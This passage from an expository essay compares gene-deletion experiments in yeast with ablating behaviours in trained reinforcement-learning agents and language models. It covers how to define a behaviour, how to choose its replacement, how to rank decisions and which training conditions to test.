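Harrison, Papp and colleagues (2007), in *Plasticity of genetic interactions in metabolic networks of yeast*, came to a similar view from a computer model of yeast metabolism. They simulated every pair of deletions in 53 nutritional environments and found 98 synthetically lethal pairs. Only 14% of the pairs were lethal in every environment, and half were lethal in just one or two. If selection had kept the genes as backups for each other, species that have one gene of a pair should tend to have the other. The researchers found no such tendency beyond chance. They concluded that the genes in a pair have at least partly separate functions and that their ability to compensate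 for each other is a byproduct.

One pair of genes that Harrison and colleagues tested in living yeast shows how this can happen. CHO2 and PCT1 belong to two different pathways for making phosphatidylcholine, a component of membranes. In rich medium, either pathway is enough. In a minimal medium without choline, the pathway that uses PCT1 can't make enough, and cells without CHO2 grow slowly. CHO2 therefore seems dispensable only when the medium supplies choline. The model is a rough guide, since only about half of the 49 predictions that the team could check were correct.

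### What else differs between the strains

Even a large and repeatable growth defect may have a cause other than the missing gene, such as a second mutation. Selection favours faster growth, so over many generations a slow-growing deletion strain may acquire mutations that compensate for the deletion. *Genetic interaction network has a very limited impact on the evolutionary trajectories* describes two earlier sets of experiments in which this happened quickly. About a fifth of the protein-altering mutations in those experiments probably disabled the protein, so a single-deletion strain may also have lost the function of a second gene.

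Estimates of how much secondary mutations matter vary. Turco and colleagues compared strains with and without signs of these mutations and concluded that they raise the relative risk of linking a gene to the wrong function by at most 3%. In *The impact of the genetic background on gene deletion phenotypes*, Galardini, Busby and colleagues (2019) remade 16 deletions in each of four yeast strains and compared them with the library versions in ten conditions. Almost 18% of the phenotypes differed between the two versions in the standard laboratory strain, against less than 3% in each of the other three strains. They attribute the difference to mutations accumulated in the older library.

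The two estimates are compatible because Turco and colleagues asked about functions inferred from many screens. A pattern across hundreds of screens can be reliable despite errors that would make a single result worthless. For a claim based on one growth defect in one condition, the higher figure seems more relevant, though it comes from only 16 genes.

Another possible cause is the absence of nutrient genes that laboratory strains lack for convenience. The builders of the deletion collection thought this was harmless, but the strains grow more slowly than their ancestor, survive starvation less well and have altered gene activity. In *Comparative functional genomic screens of three yeast deletion collections reveal unexpected effects*, Acton, Lee and colleagues (2017) compared the original collection with two versions in which other researchers had restored the missing genes. One version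 carries them on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosomes, and the other acquired them through crosses with another strain.

Neither repair made the yeast fully normal. In a medium without histidine, leucine or uracil, cells with the first repair survive only if they keep the plasmid. Deleting any of 73 genes made these cells grow poorly in all three media. Many of these genes help dividing cells copy their chromosomes and share them out, so a cell missing one is likely to lose the plasmid. A researcher who didn't know about the plasmid might have concluded that yeast needs dozens of chromosome genes to make histidine. Acton and colleagues used the shared pattern of 73 genes as a new baseline, and the genes that yeast needs to make each nutrient then stood out.

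In the crossed version, strains without CPA1, a gene for making arginine, grew badly in most conditions. In the other collections, the same deletion did harm only when the medium lacked arginine. The difference is probably because every strain in the crossed version also lacks the main protein that imports arginine. The range of conditions in which CPA1 matters therefore seems to depend on another gene, which the experiment was not about.

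Restoring the nutrient genes also removed some strains from the test. Of 849 deletion strains that other researchers listed as slow-growing, 54% were missing from the crossed collection and 28% from the plasmid collection, compared with 11% from the original collection. The builders selected for cells that could grow in minimal medium, and strains that grow poorly there dropped out.

A deletion may also disturb the gene next to it, as happened in the 2002 screen. In the measurements that Turco and colleagues examined, genes immediately beside a deletion were 12 times as likely to change in activity as genes farther away, but only 0.9% of these adjacent genes changed. The best check is to put the deleted gene back. Turco and colleagues did this for a little-known gene, YHR045W, whose loss makes yeast sensitive to hydroxyurea, a drug that blocks DNA synthesis. An intact copy of the gene on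 a plasmid corrected the defect, but a copy of a nearby gene that might also have been responsible did not.

Putting the gene back shows that it matters in that strain, but it may not matter in others. Galardini and colleagues measured colony growth for 3,786 deletions in four strains and 38 conditions. On average, 18.5% of the phenotypes differed between two strains, and only 9–24% of each strain's phenotypes appeared in all four. Missed detections may partly explain this low overlap. If an assay detects a real effect 70% of the time, it will detect the effect in all four strains only 24% of the time.

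Only 3–5% of the phenotypes that differed between two strains changed direction, so that the same deletion made one strain more sensitive to a stress and the other more resistant. Biologists would have expected some of the effects that all four strains shared, such as sensitivity to osmotic stress in cells without HOG1, a gene central to the osmotic stress response. An effect like this is much better evidence of past selection than one that appears in a single laboratory strain, because selection on the ancestors of these strains must have acted in many genetic backgrounds.

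Galardini and colleagues also looked for genetic variants that explain differences in growth among 925 yeast isolates. The genes they found for a given condition were no more likely than other genes to have a deletion phenotype in that condition. Deletion phenotypes are therefore a poor guide to which genes make wild strains differ. This doesn't rule out past selection, since strong selection would tend to remove harmful variants, and most natural variants do less damage than a complete deletion.

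### Selection on effects too small to measure

A researcher can infer too much about past selection from a growth defect, but may also wrongly conclude from the lack of one that selection did not maintain the gene. Selection works over far more generations than any experiment, so it can act on defects that an experiment misses.

How small a cost selection can act on depends on the effective population size, N. This is the size of an idealised population in which gene frequencies would drift at random as much as they do in the real one. Suppose that losing a gene has an average cost s, and that each cell carries one copy. By a standard approximation in population genetics, mutations that destroy the gene take over the population at

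2Ns / (e^(2Ns) − 1)

times the rate of mutations with no effect. When s is a tenth of 1/N, the ratio is 0.90, so selection makes little difference. At s = 1/N it is 0.31, and at s = 5/N it is less than one in two thousand. Selection therefore begins to preserve a gene when the cost of losing it is somewhere near 1/N.

If N is ten million, which is plausible for yeast, that disadvantage is about one part in ten million. The most sensitive growth measurements that Giaever and Nislow mention detect differences of 1%, which is 100,000 times larger. In a mixed culture, a strain with a disadvantage of one in ten million would take ten million generations to fall to half its initial share, or more than two thousand years at twelve generations a day.

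Mutation sets a second limit. If a working gene breaks with probability u per generation, broken copies settle at a share of about u/s, so selection can keep the working gene common only if s is well above u. Even so, the smallest fitness disadvantage that selection can act on is probably far below what a laboratory can measure.

The average reduction in fitness from losing a gene can also come from a rare condition. Suppose the loss reduces fitness by 10% in a condition that makes up one generation in 100,000. The average reduction is then one in a million, which is ten times 1/N when N is ten million. Selection could preserve the gene for that condition alone, provided the condition returned before mutations destroyed the gene.

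A gene whose loss has no visible effect in the laboratory may therefore persist because it gives a small constant benefit or a larger occasional one. Thatcher and colleagues tested the first possibility in "Marginal fitness contributions of nonessential genes in yeast" (1998). They grew mutants with no obvious defect in direct competition with their parent strain under ordinary laboratory conditions, and most of the mutants were at a measurable disadvantage.

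The simulations in *A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms* also produced organisms with many genes of small effect. Almost every gene was essential in simple organisms, but deleting a gene from a complex one usually lowered fitness by less than 0.5%, which even the 1% method would miss. The percentages don't apply to yeast, but the example shows that evolution can produce a genome in which most genes seem nearly dispensable.

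In 2004, Papp, Pál and Hurst used a model of yeast metabolism to estimate that 37–68% of the apparently dispensable genes in the model matter in conditions that laboratories had not yet examined. A smaller share were dispensable because a duplicate gene or another pathway compensates for their loss. Harrison and colleagues later pooled published screens covering 31 conditions. Of 4,823 genes that yeast can lose in rich medium, 963 were essential or important for growth in at least one of the conditions, most of them in only one or a few. The researchers inferred that many more such effects remain to be found.

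Comparing species can provide evidence that evolution has preserved a gene, without any growth assay. Ubiquitin, a small protein that cells attach to other proteins, often to mark them for destruction, has 76 amino acids, and only three differ between yeast and humans. Yeast tolerates changes at many of these positions under ordinary laboratory conditions, even though such close similarity suggests that almost any change would be harmful. Mavor and colleagues (2016) measured the growth of yeast with altered ubiquitin in the presence of several chemicals and found that more positions were sensitive to change. These chemicals may have played no part in the protein's history, but cells under stress seem less able to compensate for a slightly defective protein.

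## Defining the behaviour and choosing its replacement

The builders of the yeast collection could say exactly what each deletion removed, because a gene has a start and an end. A behaviour has no such boundaries, so a researcher who wants to remove "pauses at corners" from a trained policy has to decide which moments count as pauses and what the agent should do instead. Both decisions affect the measured loss, and a careless choice of replacement can affect it more than removing the behaviour does.

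### From a description to a detector

Suppose an agent moves through a maze one square at a time. At each step it can go forward, turn left, turn right or wait. A detector is a rule b(h, a) that takes the agent's history, h, and its chosen action, a, and gives 1 if the behaviour is occurring and 0 otherwise. If the behaviour is pausing before corners, the rule might give 1 whenever the agent is on a square next to a corner and chooses to wait.

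This rule wrongly counts a wait as a pause when another agent is blocking the way. It also misses an agent that turns left and then right again, which uses two steps and leaves the agent as it was. If the rule misses many pauses, they stay in place and the measured loss will usually be too small. If it catches other behaviour, the ablation removes that too, and the measured loss includes the effect. Comparing the rule's labels with a few hundred hand-labelled steps gives a rough estimate of both error rates. The researcher should settle on the rule before looking at any returns, because it's easy to keep adjusting a definition until the loss looks right.

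Some behaviours can be identified only after they have ended. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that plays a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent sometimes walks in a loop back to where it started without touching a box. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step and the loop changes nothing in the puzzle, so it could plausibly be a byproduct.

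The researchers defined a cycle as a sequence of steps that starts and ends in the same state. After merging overlapping cycles, they found 13,702 in a set of medium-difficulty levels. When a level has become unsolvable, the agent walks in circles until time runs out, and these circles also meet the definition. In one experiment the researchers therefore excluded any cycles after the agent had placed its last box.

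With a detector in hand, the researcher can write down the ablated policy. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, do this with a set of states, M. The agent follows the original policy π outside M and takes a replacement action r inside it:

π′(s) = π(s) if s is outside M

π′(s) = r(s) if s is in M

If M contains every square next to a corner, this overrides every decision the agent makes there, including which way to turn. The detector can limit the replacement to steps where the policy would actually have paused:

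π′(h) = π(h) if b(h, π(h)) = 0

π′(h) = r(h) if b(h, π(h)) = 1

If a policy chooses partly at random, the researcher first has to draw its action and then test that action with the detector. For a behaviour like the Sokoban loops, the researcher can run the policy ahead in a copy of the simulator, see whether a loop follows, and go back to the step where the loop would begin.

### What the agent does instead

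Pouget and colleagues mostly used "repeat the previous action" as the replacement. An agent on its way to a corner has usually just stepped forward, so repeating that action would keep it moving without a pause. This tests whether the agent needs to make a fresh decision at that point. The replacement can go wrong in ways that have little to do with pausing. If it covers every decision near the corner, the agent may walk into the wall until the episode ends. If the detector flags a pause only at its second step, the previous action was a wait, and repeating it prolongs the pause.

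Replacing the behaviour with a random action requires no knowledge of the task and tests whether the policy's choice is better than an arbitrary one. Near a cliff, almost any sensible action is better than an arbitrary one, so a large loss there is only weak evidence that pausing in particular matters. Researchers can make the comparison fairer by restricting the random choice. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025), which presents a method for explaining how teams of agents behave, draws random actions only from the legal ones and, in a driving task, excludes manoeuvres that would cause a collision. But if the agent pauses at corners to avoid collisions, excluding those manoeuvres would hide the loss that the researcher is looking for.

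Taking the policy's next-best action changes less. The network computes its action probabilities from scores, usually with the softmax function. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) describes how to remove an action by adding the logarithm of a number close to zero to its score. Its probability falls to zero, and the softmax shares it out among the other actions in proportion:

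p′(a) = p(a) / (1 − p(wait)) for every action a other than waiting

The researcher can draw from these probabilities or always take the most likely remaining action. Both methods test what the policy loses when it can't wait but its other preferences stay the same. However, the next-best action may do the same job as waiting. The agent may turn left and right instead, much as a duplicate gene can compensate for a deleted one. Also, a policy that waits at a corner 99% of the time has had little training on the alternatives, so their ranking may be close to arbitrary.

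Redrawing an action from the unchanged policy looks similar but is a different test. *CARL* (2025) redrew the actions of an agent that answers questions by searching the web, in 294 states from 70 tasks. Redrawing had almost no effect on the reward in more than half of the states, which the paper calls low in criticality, while the reward's standard deviation was above 0.4 in around 10%. However, an agent that always crouches on ice will crouch again on every redraw, so the reward won't vary even if the crouch prevents a fall. Redrawing finds decisions where the policy's own uncertainty affects the reward, but it can miss habits that the policy has learned thoroughly.

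The replacement can also come from an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training. This tests what later training added in the states where the behaviour occurs. If the agent already paused at corners at that checkpoint, the two policies will act alike and the loss will be zero, however useful the pauses are.

A researcher can choose a replacement that removes the behaviour but keeps its suspected benefit. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the Sokoban agent walks in loops to gain time to plan. Its network carries information from one step to the next, so it can keep planning while the agent walks. The researchers gave the agent "thinking steps", in which it sees the same picture again and its chosen action has no effect on the game. Six thinking steps at the start of each level removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop of N steps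 with N thinking steps, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

So the agent mostly needs the time, not the walking. Measurements inside the network support this. On hard levels, a simple model that reads the planned box moves from the network's activity gained 0.96 percentage points of accuracy per step during loops and 0.60 at comparable moments outside them. Measuring how much the time helps would require a different replacement, one that prevents the loop without giving the agent any thinking steps.

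### Retraining without the behaviour

All of these replacements leave the policy's weights unchanged. The researcher could instead train a new policy with the behaviour forbidden and compare its return with the original policy's. This tests whether training can find an equally good policy that never pauses at corners, which may be what an engineer wants to know, but it is a poor test of whether the pauses do anything in the existing policy.

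Write J for a policy's average return. The loss from ablation is J(π) − J(π′), and the loss from retraining is J(π) − J(π*), where π* is the best policy that never shows the behaviour. The ablated policy π′ is itself one of the policies that never show it, provided that the detector works and the replacement isn't another pause. Therefore J(π*) is at least as large as J(π′), and

J(π) − J(π*) ≤ J(π) − J(π′)

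The difference between the two losses is how much the agent can compensate by learning to do something else. An agent that can't pause might learn to approach corners slowly or take wider turns. Its return could then match the original agent's, even though removing the pauses from the original policy would cause many collisions. The pauses would still have a function in the original policy, just as a yeast gene still has a function when a strain lacking it acquires compensating mutations.

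The Sokoban agent provides a partial example. It originally had no action for standing still. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions that had one, with a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 points for using it, and kept the penalty for a move at 0.1. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the new agents did it, but the total number of steps spent standing still or walking in loops stayed roughly constant. Someone who counted only the loops would have concluded that the new agents had less need to pace, when they were gaining the time by standing still instead. The researchers didn't forbid the loops, but a ban would favour a substitute at least as strongly.

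The inequality also assumes that training finds the best policy available, which it often doesn't. Two runs that differ only in their random starting weights can end with different returns, so the researcher needs several runs with the ban and several without. A ban may also make the task easier to learn. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) describes a task in which the law limits how often an agent may choose "off". During training, researchers forbade that action unless predicted consumption was above a threshold. Without any such restriction, the agent failed to learn an effective policy. A retrained policy can therefore do better than the original because the ban helped it explore, even if the forbidden behaviour was useful.

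### Removing parts of the network

Another way to remove a behaviour is to disable the part of the network that seems to produce it. Researchers may replace that part's activations, the numbers it passes to the rest of the network, with zero, with their average over many steps, or with values recorded at another moment. The rest of the network may never normally receive zero, or the average if the activations usually jump between two extremes. Values from another moment are individually realistic but may conflict with activity elsewhere in the network. Any of these replacements can lower the return by making the network malfunction.

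Taufeeque and colleagues had this problem when they edited activations to redirect the Sokoban agent's planned moves. Large edits sometimes made it act at random, and small ones could fail to redirect it. There may also be no convenient part to remove. When the researchers tried to detect from the network's activity whether the agent was in a loop, their detector scored only 31% on a measure that combines missed and false detections. Always answering "yes" would have scored 12.8%.

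### Ranking decisions by replacing them at random

A researcher who has no particular behaviour in mind can replace decisions throughout an episode and see which matter. Pouget and colleagues adapted a method for this that programmers use to find bugs. Programmers run many tests, record which lines of code ran in each, and suspect the lines that ran more often in failed tests.

For a policy, each test is an episode with some of the policy's actions replaced. The first time the agent reaches a state, the computer replaces the policy's action with probability 0.2 (0.4 in one task). If the agent returns to that state in the same episode, the computer sticks to its earlier choice of whether to replace the action. States that the agent never reaches don't use up any tests. The episode passes if it meets a condition, usually a minimum reward.

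For each state there are then four counts. Among the episodes that visited the state, let R_f be the number that failed with its action replaced and R_p the number that passed with it replaced. Let K_f and K_p be the numbers that failed and passed with the policy's action kept. Pouget and colleagues used four scoring formulas, one of which bears the name Ochiai. Their labels, taken literally, would give a high Ochiai score to states where keeping the policy's action goes with failure. To measure importance, the formula has to treat the replacement as the suspected bug:

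score = R_f / √((R_f + K_f)(R_f + R_p))

Suppose 1,000 episodes visit a state and 500 of them fail. In 200 of the 1,000, the computer replaces the action taken in that state. If 180 of those 200 fail, the state's score is 180/√(500 × 200), or 0.57. If only 100 of the 200 fail, the same proportion as in the other 800 episodes, the score is 0.32. The researchers use the scores only to rank the states.

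Atari video games have millions of different screens, too many to rank individually, so the researchers treated similar screens as one state. They cropped each picture, shrank it to 18 by 14 pixels and reduced the shades of grey. They then tested the ranking with pruned policies, which keep the original decisions in the highest-ranked states and take the replacement action everywhere else. The researchers restored the original decisions in more and more states until the agent recovered 90% of its original performance. For Atari, they counted the score of random play as 0%.

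The table shows the smallest share of states in which the original policy had to be restored, and the share of steps it then controlled. In CartPole, the agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart, and MiniGrid is a small maze.

| Task | States restored, repeating the last action | Steps under the original policy, repeating the last action | Steps under the original policy, acting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
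| Breakout | 10% | 54% | 95% |
| Demon Attack | 20% | 98% | 99% |
| Pong | 21% | 42% | 96% |
| CartPole | 31% | 22% | 61% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 76% | 72% |
| Riverraid | 95% | 99% | never recovered |

When the researchers restored states in random order, they needed 65% of them for CartPole, 79% for Pong and at least 99% for the other four tasks. So the ranking contains information about which decisions matter.

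Counting states instead of steps can make a policy look much simpler than it is. In Demon Attack, the pruned policy kept the original decisions in only a fifth of the states, but the agent spent 98% of its steps in those states. In Breakout, a tenth of the states accounted for more than half of the steps. A researcher who reports that 80% or 90% of a policy's decisions are unnecessary should therefore say whether the percentage refers to states or steps.

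CartPole is the exception, since 31% of the states accounted for only 22% of the steps. The pole is near the centre most of the time, where a wrong push does little harm because the agent can correct it. The decisions ranked most important were at the much rarer angles where the pole was close to falling. Pouget and colleagues also ranked states by how often the agent visited them. This appeared to work well only because it left the original policy in control for most of the episode, and it did much worse when judged by the share of steps.

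They also compared the CartPole policy, which averaged a reward of 200, with one whose training they had stopped early, which averaged 97. The two policies chose the same action in about 64% of states overall. They agreed in 80% of the top tenth of states by importance, but often disagreed in the tenth that the agent visited most. The agent seems to have learned the most important decisions first. If a researcher took replacement actions from the weaker policy, those decisions would mostly stay the same and would seem to contribute little.

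### What "unimportant" means in this test

In six Atari games, including Boxing and Alien, the pruned policy never recovered 90% of the original policy's performance. The agent took the replacement action in any state that hadn't come up during the ranking, so restoring every ranked state didn't restore the whole policy. In Boxing, 75% of the states it visited were new, and it recovered only 30% of the original performance. The shortfall in these games therefore doesn't mean that every decision in them matters.

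The figures for the other games are upper limits on how many decisions the agent needs, because a better ranking might have reached 90% with fewer. They are also optimistic, because at each point the researchers report the best result from any of their four formulas, and they count a result as achieved if a policy with fewer restored states had already achieved it. Someone who chose one formula in advance might do worse.

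The more serious limits concern which episodes the researchers ran and what they counted as success. They stopped every Atari episode after 600 steps to save time, so they could not detect the benefit of a habit that helps only later in the game. They also set the pass mark so that passes and failures would be roughly balanced, and for 14 of the 23 games it was zero. In Breakout, where the score can't be negative, a pass mark of zero presumably meant scoring at least one point, while the original policy averages 19.6 points in 600 steps. In Riverraid the mark was 80 points, and the original policy averages 5,485. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not treat a decision as important if it mattered only after the agent had reached the pass mark.

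The choice of replacement matters too. Pouget and colleagues repeated the experiment with random actions and reported that their conclusions did not change. That is reasonable for their general claim that many decisions are dispensable, but it doesn't hold for individual tasks. When random actions replaced repeated ones, the share of steps that needed the original policy rose from 42% to 96% in Pong but fell from 97% to 71% in Phoenix. In three games, performance recovered with repeated actions but not with random ones.

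A low rank therefore means that replacing the policy's action with one particular alternative rarely turned a pass into a failure in these episodes. Like a yeast screen run only in rich medium, it doesn't measure the effect of the change under other conditions.

Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, avoid relying on a sample of episodes. They require a complete model of the environment, with the probability of every outcome of every action. Let e(s, a) be the highest probability of staying safe that any policy could achieve after taking action a in state s. The importance of the state is the difference between its best and worst actions:

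rank(s) = max e(s, a) − min e(s, a)

This method covers rare states as thoroughly as common ones, as long as the model includes them. But it measures how much a decision in each state could matter if the agent acted perfectly afterwards, so a state can rank high even if the actual policy would do equally well with or without its usual action. It is therefore more useful for deciding where to test a behaviour than for measuring what the behaviour contributes.

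### Decisions that matter only together

Ranking states one at a time can miss a behaviour that extends over several steps. If an agent pauses for three steps at a corner and the computer replaces one of them, the other two may be enough to avoid a collision. Each step would then seem unimportant, although replacing all three would cause a collision.

In *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, Levin and Chockler (2024) look for groups of states instead. In some episodes they replace most of the agent's decisions, and if the agent still succeeds, they record the decisions they kept. In other episodes they replace only a few, and if the agent fails, they record the ones they replaced. They then use principal component analysis to find states that tend to appear together in these records. They test each group by keeping the agent's original decisions only in those states and measuring the reward.

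In the Atari game Krull, one version of this method needed the original policy on fewer steps than any ranking of single states did. Levin and Chockler infer that some decisions in Krull have little effect individually but a large effect together. Results elsewhere were mixed. In Bowling, their best version reached 80% of the original reward slightly before a ranking by number of visits did, but the ranking by visits reached 95% first. The Krull result suggests that someone who already has a behaviour in mind should replace all of its steps at once before concluding that it does nothing.

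### Language models and their earlier checkpoints

Since 2025, researchers have done similar experiments on language models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. A language model writes one token (usually a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model is treated as a policy, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The earlier checkpoint is the base model, which is the model before reinforcement learning.

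Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a small model on 120 problems from a mathematics competition. The base model solved 10.0% of them on an average attempt and the trained model 19.3%. The researchers then generated solutions with the base model, but used the trained model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. They did this at about 4% of tokens, which raised the success rate to 18.4% and recovered about nine-tenths of the improvement from training.

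The base model normally picks its tokens partly at random, so inserting a fixed choice also removes some randomness. To control for this, the researchers instead inserted the base model's own first choice in such places, after the trained model's usual opening word. The success rate was only 14.7%, so most of the remaining gain must come from what the trained model chooses. Those choices also affect much more than 4% of the text, because the base model continues from each inserted token. Its average solution grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, nearly as long as the trained model's.

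*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that correcting 1–4% of tokens reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. The base model always wrote its first choice, and the researchers replaced that token with the trained model's first choice wherever the two differed. This produces the same text that the trained model would have written if it also always wrote its first choice, so the exact match is expected. The informative findings are that the two models' first choices differ so rarely, and that inserting random alternatives in the same places didn't help.

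These experiments add the trained model's decisions to the base model and show that a few of those decisions are nearly enough to produce the improvement. Removing them from the trained model is closer to a gene deletion. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) reports both kinds of experiment, and found that replacing a small share of the trained model's choices with the base model's reduced its performance to the base model's level.

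The tokens on which two checkpoints disagree do not by themselves define a behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues examined 9,099 insertions in 38 successful solutions to problems that the base model had never solved alone, about three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording. To find out what a particular habit contributes, such as checking an intermediate result, a researcher would still need a detector for that habit.

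## Listing the conditions in which training could have favoured the behaviour

Once a researcher has a detector and a replacement action, they can measure the loss in any condition they can simulate, so they must choose which to test. Unlike a biologist who studies wild yeast, someone who trained a policy can usually look up which conditions occurred in training and how often, and the list should start from that record. Starting there makes the list less likely to omit the condition in which training favoured the behaviour. It also limits the list's length, which reduces the risk of testing so many conditions that one of them shows a loss by chance.

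### What evaluation leaves out

During training, agents usually explore by taking some actions at random. Suppose an agent walks along a cliff, and one step in twenty goes in a random direction. Keeping one square back from the edge prevents falls, so training favours it. Researchers often switch the randomness off for evaluation. The agent then never falls, even at the edge, so keeping back only makes its route longer. An ablation at that point would suggest that the habit is useless or slightly harmful.

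Developers who train robots in simulation often vary the friction, weights and motor strength between episodes, so that the robot will cope with real floors. Testing the floor with one foot may help only when the grip is unpredictable, so an evaluation on one standard floor would not show the benefit. Short evaluations can also miss benefits, because a robot that walks slowly to save its battery gains nothing if every episode ends before the battery could run out.

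Training conditions also change over time. A curriculum starts with easy levels and moves to harder ones, and a behaviour that helped on the easy levels may persist on the harder ones. In self-play, where an agent learns by playing copies of itself, it may meet older copies that use an attack the newer ones no longer use. A defence against that attack will look pointless in a match between two final policies. Even with a fixed set of levels, a weak agent reaches states that a strong one avoids. A walking robot that often falls benefits from holding its arms out to break the fall, and it may still hold them out when it almost never falls.

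Evaluation may also measure success differently from training. Developers often add shaping rewards, which are extra points for progress such as moving closer to a goal, and then report only the task score. A behaviour that earned shaping rewards may add nothing to that score. Training may even reward randomness, as it did slightly for the Sokoban agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied. A researcher should therefore measure how much removing the behaviour lowers both the task score and everything that training rewarded.

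The table lists where to look for each of these conditions and what to restore when testing the behaviour.

| Training condition | Where to find it | What to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration noise | Noise settings and their schedule | The noise level in use at each checkpoint |
| Randomised physics and sensors | Configuration files, episode seeds | The full range, with each episode's values recorded |
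| Early curriculum levels | Level schedule, level names in the logs | Old levels, in their original proportions |
| Past opponents | Saved opponents, the rule for choosing them | Separate matches against each opponent |
| Shaping rewards and bonuses | The version of the reward code used in training | Each part of the reward, reported separately |
| Long episodes | Time limits, discount, rules for ending an episode | Episodes of the original length |
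| States that weaker versions reached | Early checkpoints | Starting states saved while those checkpoints played |

The researcher also needs each condition's share of training episodes at each stage, because the shares from the stage when the behaviour spread give the D(c) that applied then. If the logs record only averages, episode seeds can help to reconstruct the conditions. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and with the same software it will usually rebuild the same level and physics. It will often fail to reproduce a whole training run, because small timing differences between parallel machines change the order of the data. If nobody saved the early checkpoints, the researcher can repeat the start of training with a new seed to see which conditions a typical young agent meets, although the new agent may never acquire the behaviour.

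### Visits times advantage

A condition on this list could have favoured the behaviour, but only if the behaviour earned more reward there than the alternatives did. The policy gradient theorem shows how much each state contributes. Let J be a policy's average return and n(s) the average number of visits to state s in an episode. Let Q(s, a) be the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in s and then follows its policy. The theorem states that

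∇J = Σ_s n(s) Σ_a Q(s, a) ∇π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability of taking a in s, and ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases a quantity fastest. Changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits, but the formula needs no separate term for this because Q already includes everything that happens later. With discounting, later visits should count for less in n(s), though many training programs ignore this.

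Suppose the policy stores a separate score for each action in each state and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. The formula then gives the push on the score of a behaviour b:

push = n(s) · π(b|s) · A(s, b)

A(s, b) is the advantage of b, which is Q(s, b) minus the return the agent expects from s if it follows its policy. With only one state, this is the same as the expression wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄) for a mixture of policies. Selection on a behaviour is therefore the sum of these pushes over the states where the behaviour could occur. A large advantage adds nothing to this sum if the agent never visits the state.

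The advantage is a misleading measure once a behaviour has become a habit. Let p be the probability of the behaviour and Δ the difference in expected return between showing it and doing something else. Since the policy's own average already includes the behaviour, the advantage is only (1 − p)Δ, and

push = n · p(1 − p) · Δ

Suppose a robot meets two shiny floors per episode and gains 5 points (Δ) each time it crouches on one instead of doing something else. When it crouches 10% of the time, training's push towards crouching is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 5, or 0.9. When it crouches 99% of the time, the push is only about 0.1, although crouching is as useful as before. To see the benefit in a trained policy, the researcher has to estimate Δ by forcing the agent to do something else.

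They can do this at a series of checkpoints:

1. Run the checkpoint in the training conditions of its time. Count how often the agent reaches states where the behaviour could occur, and how often it shows the behaviour there.
2. Save the simulator in a few hundred of these states, together with the network's memory if it has one.
3. Continue from each saved state twice, once with the whole behaviour and once with the replacement. After that, let the same checkpoint choose all the actions in both runs, with the same random numbers where possible.
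4. Average the difference in training reward to get Δ for each condition, then multiply by the visits and by p(1 − p).

The most informative checkpoints are those from just before and during the behaviour's first rise in frequency. At those checkpoints, a natural replacement for the behaviour is whatever the agent did before acquiring it. Later measurements can mislead because the rest of the policy adapts. A robot that has always crouched on ice may never have learned to recover from a slip, so removing the crouch from the final policy may reduce reward far more than the crouch increased it when it first spread. A later Δ can also be too small. If a shaping reward made the behaviour common and developers then withdrew that reward, the behaviour may persist because training doesn't strongly penalise it.

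The calculation uses the true expected return, but a training algorithm has only estimates of it. These often come partly from a second network, the critic, which predicts future reward. If the critic overrates some states, training can strengthen a behaviour that doesn't earn more reward. If the logs contain the estimated advantages, comparing them with the measured Δ may reveal this error.

### Behaviours that reward did not hold in place

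Shared weights can also spread a behaviour to states where it never earned any reward, as with the robot's crouch on staircases. If the network is about equally sensitive to its weights on ice and on stairs, one small update changes the score for crouching on stairs by roughly

α (g_stairs + k · g_ice)

where α is the step size and g is the push in each place. The number k measures how much the two scores depend on the same weights. It is 0 if they share nothing that matters and 1 if the network treats the two states alike. With a push of 0.9 on ice, −0.1 on stairs and k = 0.3, the total is 0.17 times the step size. Crouching on stairs then becomes more common although it loses reward there.

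A behaviour that spread in two conditions at the same time, but had a positive Δ in only one, may be a byproduct in the other. To check whether the robot's crouch on stairs is a byproduct of its crouch on ice, a researcher can restart training several times from an early checkpoint without the icy episodes. If the robot no longer learns to crouch on stairs, that crouch was probably a byproduct.

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that networks change their preferred actions much more often than seems necessary for reward. They studied agents that estimate the value of every action and usually take the one with the highest estimate. On Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for one type of agent and 6% for another. The first type learned from only 32 steps of experience per update, so most changes must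 have been in states outside that batch. Over ten million updates, the preferred action in an average state would change about a million times.

Experts expected preferred actions to change far more slowly. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000. Even late in training, when scores had levelled off, about 5% of preferred actions changed per update. Few of these changes were swaps between actions with the same effect. The rate of change stayed high when the researchers fixed the data that the agent learned from. It fell greatly when they replaced deep learning with a linear model, which fits the idea that updates spread to other states through shared weights.

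Churn also fell under a training method that widens the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions. Many of the changes therefore seem to occur where the agent values two actions almost equally. In such states, the agent's preferred action at one checkpoint may be an accident of the latest update rather than something training favoured. A quick first check is to save a dozen checkpoints a few updates apart and see whether the behaviour appears in all of them. If it does, reward or shared weights may be maintaining it.

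These figures come from agents that always choose the action with the highest estimate, so a tiny change in the estimates can reverse a choice. A policy that stores probabilities would change more gradually. The figures also cover only single actions in single states, and a habit that appears across thousands of states may be much more stable.

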